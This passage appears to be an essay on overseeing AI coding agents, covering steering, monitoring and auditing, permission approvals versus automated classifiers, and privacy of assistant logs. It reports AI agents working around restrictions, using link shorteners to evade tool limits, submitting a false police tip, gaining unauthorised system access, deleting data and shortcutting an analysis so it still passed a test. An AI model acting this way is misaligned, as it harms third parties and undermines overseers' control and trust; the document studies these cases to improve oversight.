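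Training programmers is still worthwhile, but they make only some of the decisions. In the roughly 400,000 Claude Code sessions covered by Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. Claude took about 10 actions per instruction on average. Expertise in the task was associated with better results, with 15% of novices' sessions ending in verified success, compared with 28% to 33% for people rated intermediate or above. However, Claude rated their expertise, and a successful session can still do damage along the way. Licensing users has a further weakness, because a licence certifies a person, who changes little in a month, while a developer can replace the model overnight.

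### Auditing, monitoring and steering

Passi and Singh studied a computational biology laboratory that tests coding agents, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, on ordinary research tasks. They distinguish three practices: setting the agent's task, limits and context before it starts (steering), following its work while it runs (monitoring), and, after it finishes, reconstructing what it did (auditing).

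They also list four things that effective oversight requires:

- **Knowledge** of what the system can do and how it tends to fail.
- **Observation** of its actions and intermediate steps, as well as its output.
- **Control** over what it may do.
- **Timely intervention** when something goes wrong.

Intervention depends on the other three, since a pause button is of little use to someone who can't tell when to press it. Passi and Singh found that developers mostly give users ways to intervene and much less help with knowledge and observation.

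One of the laboratory's tasks shows why auditing has to cover more than the result. An agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the group. Instead, it used a single fly to stand for all of them. That fly happened to move at about the average speed, so the agent's final numbers were close enough to pass the test. The researchers found the error when they looked at its steps. Similarly, a company that checked only whether its login page worked the next morning could miss that the assistant had used a colleague's password to fix it.

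In the monitoring example, the lead researcher plots a walking fly's left and right legs, which should alternate, to see at a glance if the analysis has gone badly wrong. Some programming languages count from zero and others from one, and an agent that confuses them can attach every label to the wrong video frame while the plot still looks plausible. Passi and Singh present this as monitoring, but the researchers examined the runs afterwards rather than watching the agents continuously. The example therefore shows what a useful warning sign looks like, but offers little evidence that a person can follow an agent as it works.

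To steer the agent, the researchers had to decide how detailed its instructions should be. Brief instructions left the agent to work out the method itself, but the researchers worried that by writing detailed ones they had already done the part of the task that mattered. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly worse with brief instructions but cost more to run with detailed ones.

This is a close study of one laboratory, so it can't show how common such failures are. But the framework explains what went wrong with the deleted customer table. Nobody knew the assistant might delete data it judged unused, and at 2am nobody saw the deletion or could have intervened. Only steering could have prevented the loss, because a block on deletions works even when nobody is awake.

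### Approvals and interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes how people supervised Claude Code in late 2025 and early 2026, when the product still asked for approval by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, where a turn is the stretch of work between Claude starting and stopping.

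Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee Claude, but have moved from approving each action to watching and stepping in. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* interprets the same figures less favourably, as evidence that these users grant more freedom without intervening much more often. The reasons for the interruptions don't show which interpretation is right. About a third were to supply missing technical context or corrections, 17% were because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and some were because people already had all the help they needed. Neither an interruption rate nor an approval rate shows how many harmful actions people stopped.

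A company also can't count on the assistant to stop and ask. Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it, especially on complex tasks. But in *SWE-chat* (2026), a public dataset of real coding sessions, it asked in only about 3% of turns, while users interrupted in 3.5% to 5.2%. The two samples may contain different kinds of users and work.

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, but Anthropic reports that they reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes. Users were evidently reading the plans, though their rejections may have been more about a plan's direction than its safety.

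In August 2026 Anthropic also published an experiment that compared an automated classifier with 1,053 paid testers. In each tester's session, the researchers replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command that would not actually run. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The overlap between the two can be calculated from the published totals.

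| | Classifier blocked the command | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Requiring both the human reviewer and the classifier to approve each command would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands, or 89.6%. The human reviewer would have added about half a percentage point to what the classifier caught alone. Testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

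Anthropic was assessing its own product, and it benefits if customers let Claude run for longer. The testers worked in a test environment, where a bad command couldn't harm their own projects. Anthropic also reports no false-alarm rate for the classifier in this experiment, and a reviewer's catch rate means little without one. Its comparison of real sessions supports the same conclusion, but is weaker evidence. Among sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of the manually approved ones contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those under automated review. People may have chosen manual approval for riskier work.

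Even with those reservations, the gap between 13.6% and 89% is large enough to support replacing routine approvals with a separate monitor and saving people's attention for a few decisions, such as whether a plan is sensible. Anthropic still advises customers to personally review high-stakes changes to their live systems.

### The false police tip

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's models, sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had assigned the model to invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page was a police site that collects information about murders. According to Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), the model wrote "I recall seeing someone matching the description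 in the area" and left the name and contact fields blank.

CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the police about the tip on 7 October. That was 81 days after the tip, and the police hadn't known about it until then. They found it marked as spam in the site's records and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to them.

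Two days later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed this and other cases in four categories. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, got around restrictions to reach data behind a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and described most of the behaviour as "persistence", meaning that Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping when it couldn't complete a task. The disclosure led the White House to require reports from AI companies, according to *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026).

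The first thing missing from the Philadelphia test was a limit on permissions. The model could submit forms on live websites, when the test needed at most copies of those sites. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company has cut live web access for its internal evaluations, which supports this diagnosis. Supervising the person who set up the test would have revealed little, because the instruction mentioned neither police nor murders. A stop button wouldn't have helped either, since submitting a form takes only a moment.

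The second was prompt review of what the model had done. A daily check of forms sent to outside websites could have gotten the warning to the police in July instead of October. The check wouldn't have prevented the tip, but it could have kept any investigator who believed it from spending those weeks looking for a witness who didn't exist. The contact fields were blank, so the police couldn't check with the sender. A clear label on the submission would have let them discard it without waiting for Anthropic.

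The cases of persistence call for more than restrictions, because Claude looked for ways round the ones that existed. A company should treat a blocked action as a reason to read the rest of the run. Anthropic was the developer, the employer and the user in these cases, so it had all the access that other companies have to negotiate for. Its failure to catch the tip sooner suggests that records aren't enough unless someone has the job of reading them.

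### The cost of checking

Reading the records takes a lot of time. Passi and Singh describe a system of five cooperating agents that answered a question about which two US presidents' birthplaces are farthest apart from east to west. The agents exchanged 90 messages, producing a log of 7,230 words that would take a person half an hour to read at 240 words a minute.

Suppose a company runs 100 overnight jobs, each with a log of that length. Reading them all would take 50 hours every morning. Gusto, which uses Claude Code's automated review, told Anthropic that about 10% of its sessions included a blocked action. At that rate, reading only the 10 logs that contained a block and one in ten of the rest would take 9.5 hours for 19 logs. But if a harmful run triggered no block, there would be a 90% chance that nobody would read its log. Tighter permissions reduce this risk with less work, because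 a job that can't delete data or contact anyone outside has fewer ways to do harm.

Even a very large search of an AI's transcripts can come too late. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. Anthropic had told the model it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. Blocking that connection beforehand would have taken far less work than the searches that followed. A search of about 141,000 transcripts found three of the cases. Anthropic discovered the fourth, from January, only in August, while gathering transcripts to share with the outside evaluator METR. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe.

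Monitoring during a run also takes users' time when it interrupts them, though automation can limit this. The coding tool company Cursor reports that its classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and that about 7% of chats in its automated review mode are interrupted at least once. Anthropic says that business customers who use automated review complete about 25% more proposed code changes than those who don't. The customers who use it may already have been more productive, but a company that went back to approving every command would probably complete fewer changes.

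Restrictions also make a system less useful. An assistant with no web access can't look up a new error message, and a developer who tests a model without the live web learns less about how the model behaves there. Companies will be tempted to loosen limits that interfere with ordinary work, so the owner also needs the authority to refuse.

### Monitoring someone's thinking

The strongest objection to separate oversight concerns privacy. If an assistant can be part of a person's mind, as Clark and Chalmers argued a notebook can, then logging the person's exchanges with it records her thoughts. A programmer might type half an idea, see what the assistant does with it and delete everything. The log would keep the idea, though she wouldn't expect her employer to read ideas she had rejected in her head.

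Tesink, Douglas and colleagues (2024), in *Right to mental integrity and neurotechnologies*, work out what the extended mind would mean for the right to mental integrity, which protects people from interference with their minds without their consent. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Interference includes, at a minimum, intentionally changing someone's mental states by physically altering whatever those states depend on.
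2. If the mind extends beyond the body, some mental states depend partly on objects outside it, such as Otto's notebook.
3. So someone who tore the museum's address out of the notebook could infringe Otto's right, just as someone who altered Inga's memory by changing her brain would.

Tesink and colleagues don't argue that the mind extends this far. If it does, an employer who secretly altered the suggestions a programmer relied on might be interfering with her mind. Reading a log changes nothing in the assistant or in her, so an objection to monitoring needs a broader right, such as the one philosopher Andrea Lavazza proposes, which also covers reading someone's mental states without valid consent. Alternatively, the objection can rest on ordinary privacy, since reading a colleague's diary is wrong whether or not the diary is part of her mind.

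In February 2026, two US federal courts considered whether a person's exchanges with an AI system were protected from disclosure in litigation. In *United States v. Heppner*, a financial executive facing fraud charges had used Claude to prepare notes on his possible defence and later shared them with his lawyers. Judge Jed Rakoff held that attorney–client privilege didn't protect the notes because Claude isn't a lawyer and Heppner couldn't reasonably expect confidentiality under Anthropic's privacy policy. Rakoff also held that the notes weren't protected as work product, meaning material prepared for litigation, because Heppner hadn't prepared them at his lawyers' direction.

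In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, the defendants in an employment case demanded records of how the plaintiff, a woman without a lawyer, had used AI tools in the case. Magistrate Judge Anthony Patti denied the demand. He held that the work-product rule protected the material, and that she hadn't lost this protection by using ChatGPT, since using it was not the same as showing her work to an opponent. He called such programs "tools, not persons" and regarded the demand as an attempt to get at her thought process.

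The rulings can be reconciled, because Warner was acting as her own lawyer, while Heppner had lawyers and was working without their instructions. Neither judge decided whether an AI system can be part of a mind, and neither case was about an employer monitoring its staff. Still, treating ChatGPT as a tool protected Warner's thinking, because it meant that she had not confided in anyone by using it. Heppner's case, by contrast, shows a risk for a company that stores every exchange between its employees and their AI assistants, since an opponent or a prosecutor may later obtain those records.

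### Actions and drafts

A company can avoid much of the intrusion by monitoring actions but not drafts. It would log the commands that ran, the files that changed and the messages that went out, but not the suggestions a programmer rejected or the conversation that led to them. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (Bye and Kuhlmann, 2026), a paper about people who form relationships with chatbots, draws a similar distinction between interventions that limit what a product does and those that target the person's experience. Permissions are the first kind, since a company can block the deletion of customer records without reading anyone's drafts or conversations.

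The privacy objection is also weakest where separate oversight matters most. At setting 1, the programmer thinks with the assistant line by line, but it does nothing by itself. At setting 4, a record of the commands the assistant runs at 2am reveals little about her thinking beyond the instruction she wrote. The company should also log any attempt by the assistant that a monitor blocks, because the attempt was the assistant's and not a passing thought of hers.

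Some harms appear only in the drafts, as with the AI glasses that suggested a sponsored wine. The developer or an outside tester can look for such favouritism without reading what real users typed, by giving the model invented tasks and comparing its answers. Anthropic's studies of Claude Code instead have a model classify the sessions and show researchers only grouped results. This protects users' privacy, but Anthropic acknowledges that its researchers can't check the classifications by hand against the underlying data.

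After an accident, an investigator may need the conversation itself. If the assistant deleted the customer table, the log of actions shows the deletion but may not show whether the programmer told it to. The company could keep conversations sealed for a limited time, open one only after a defined kind of incident, and have someone other than the programmer's manager decide what is relevant. Passi and Singh recommend settling in advance what counts as an incident and who can demand disclosure. Asking employees to consent is a poor substitute for such rules, because someone who needs the job can't easily refuse.
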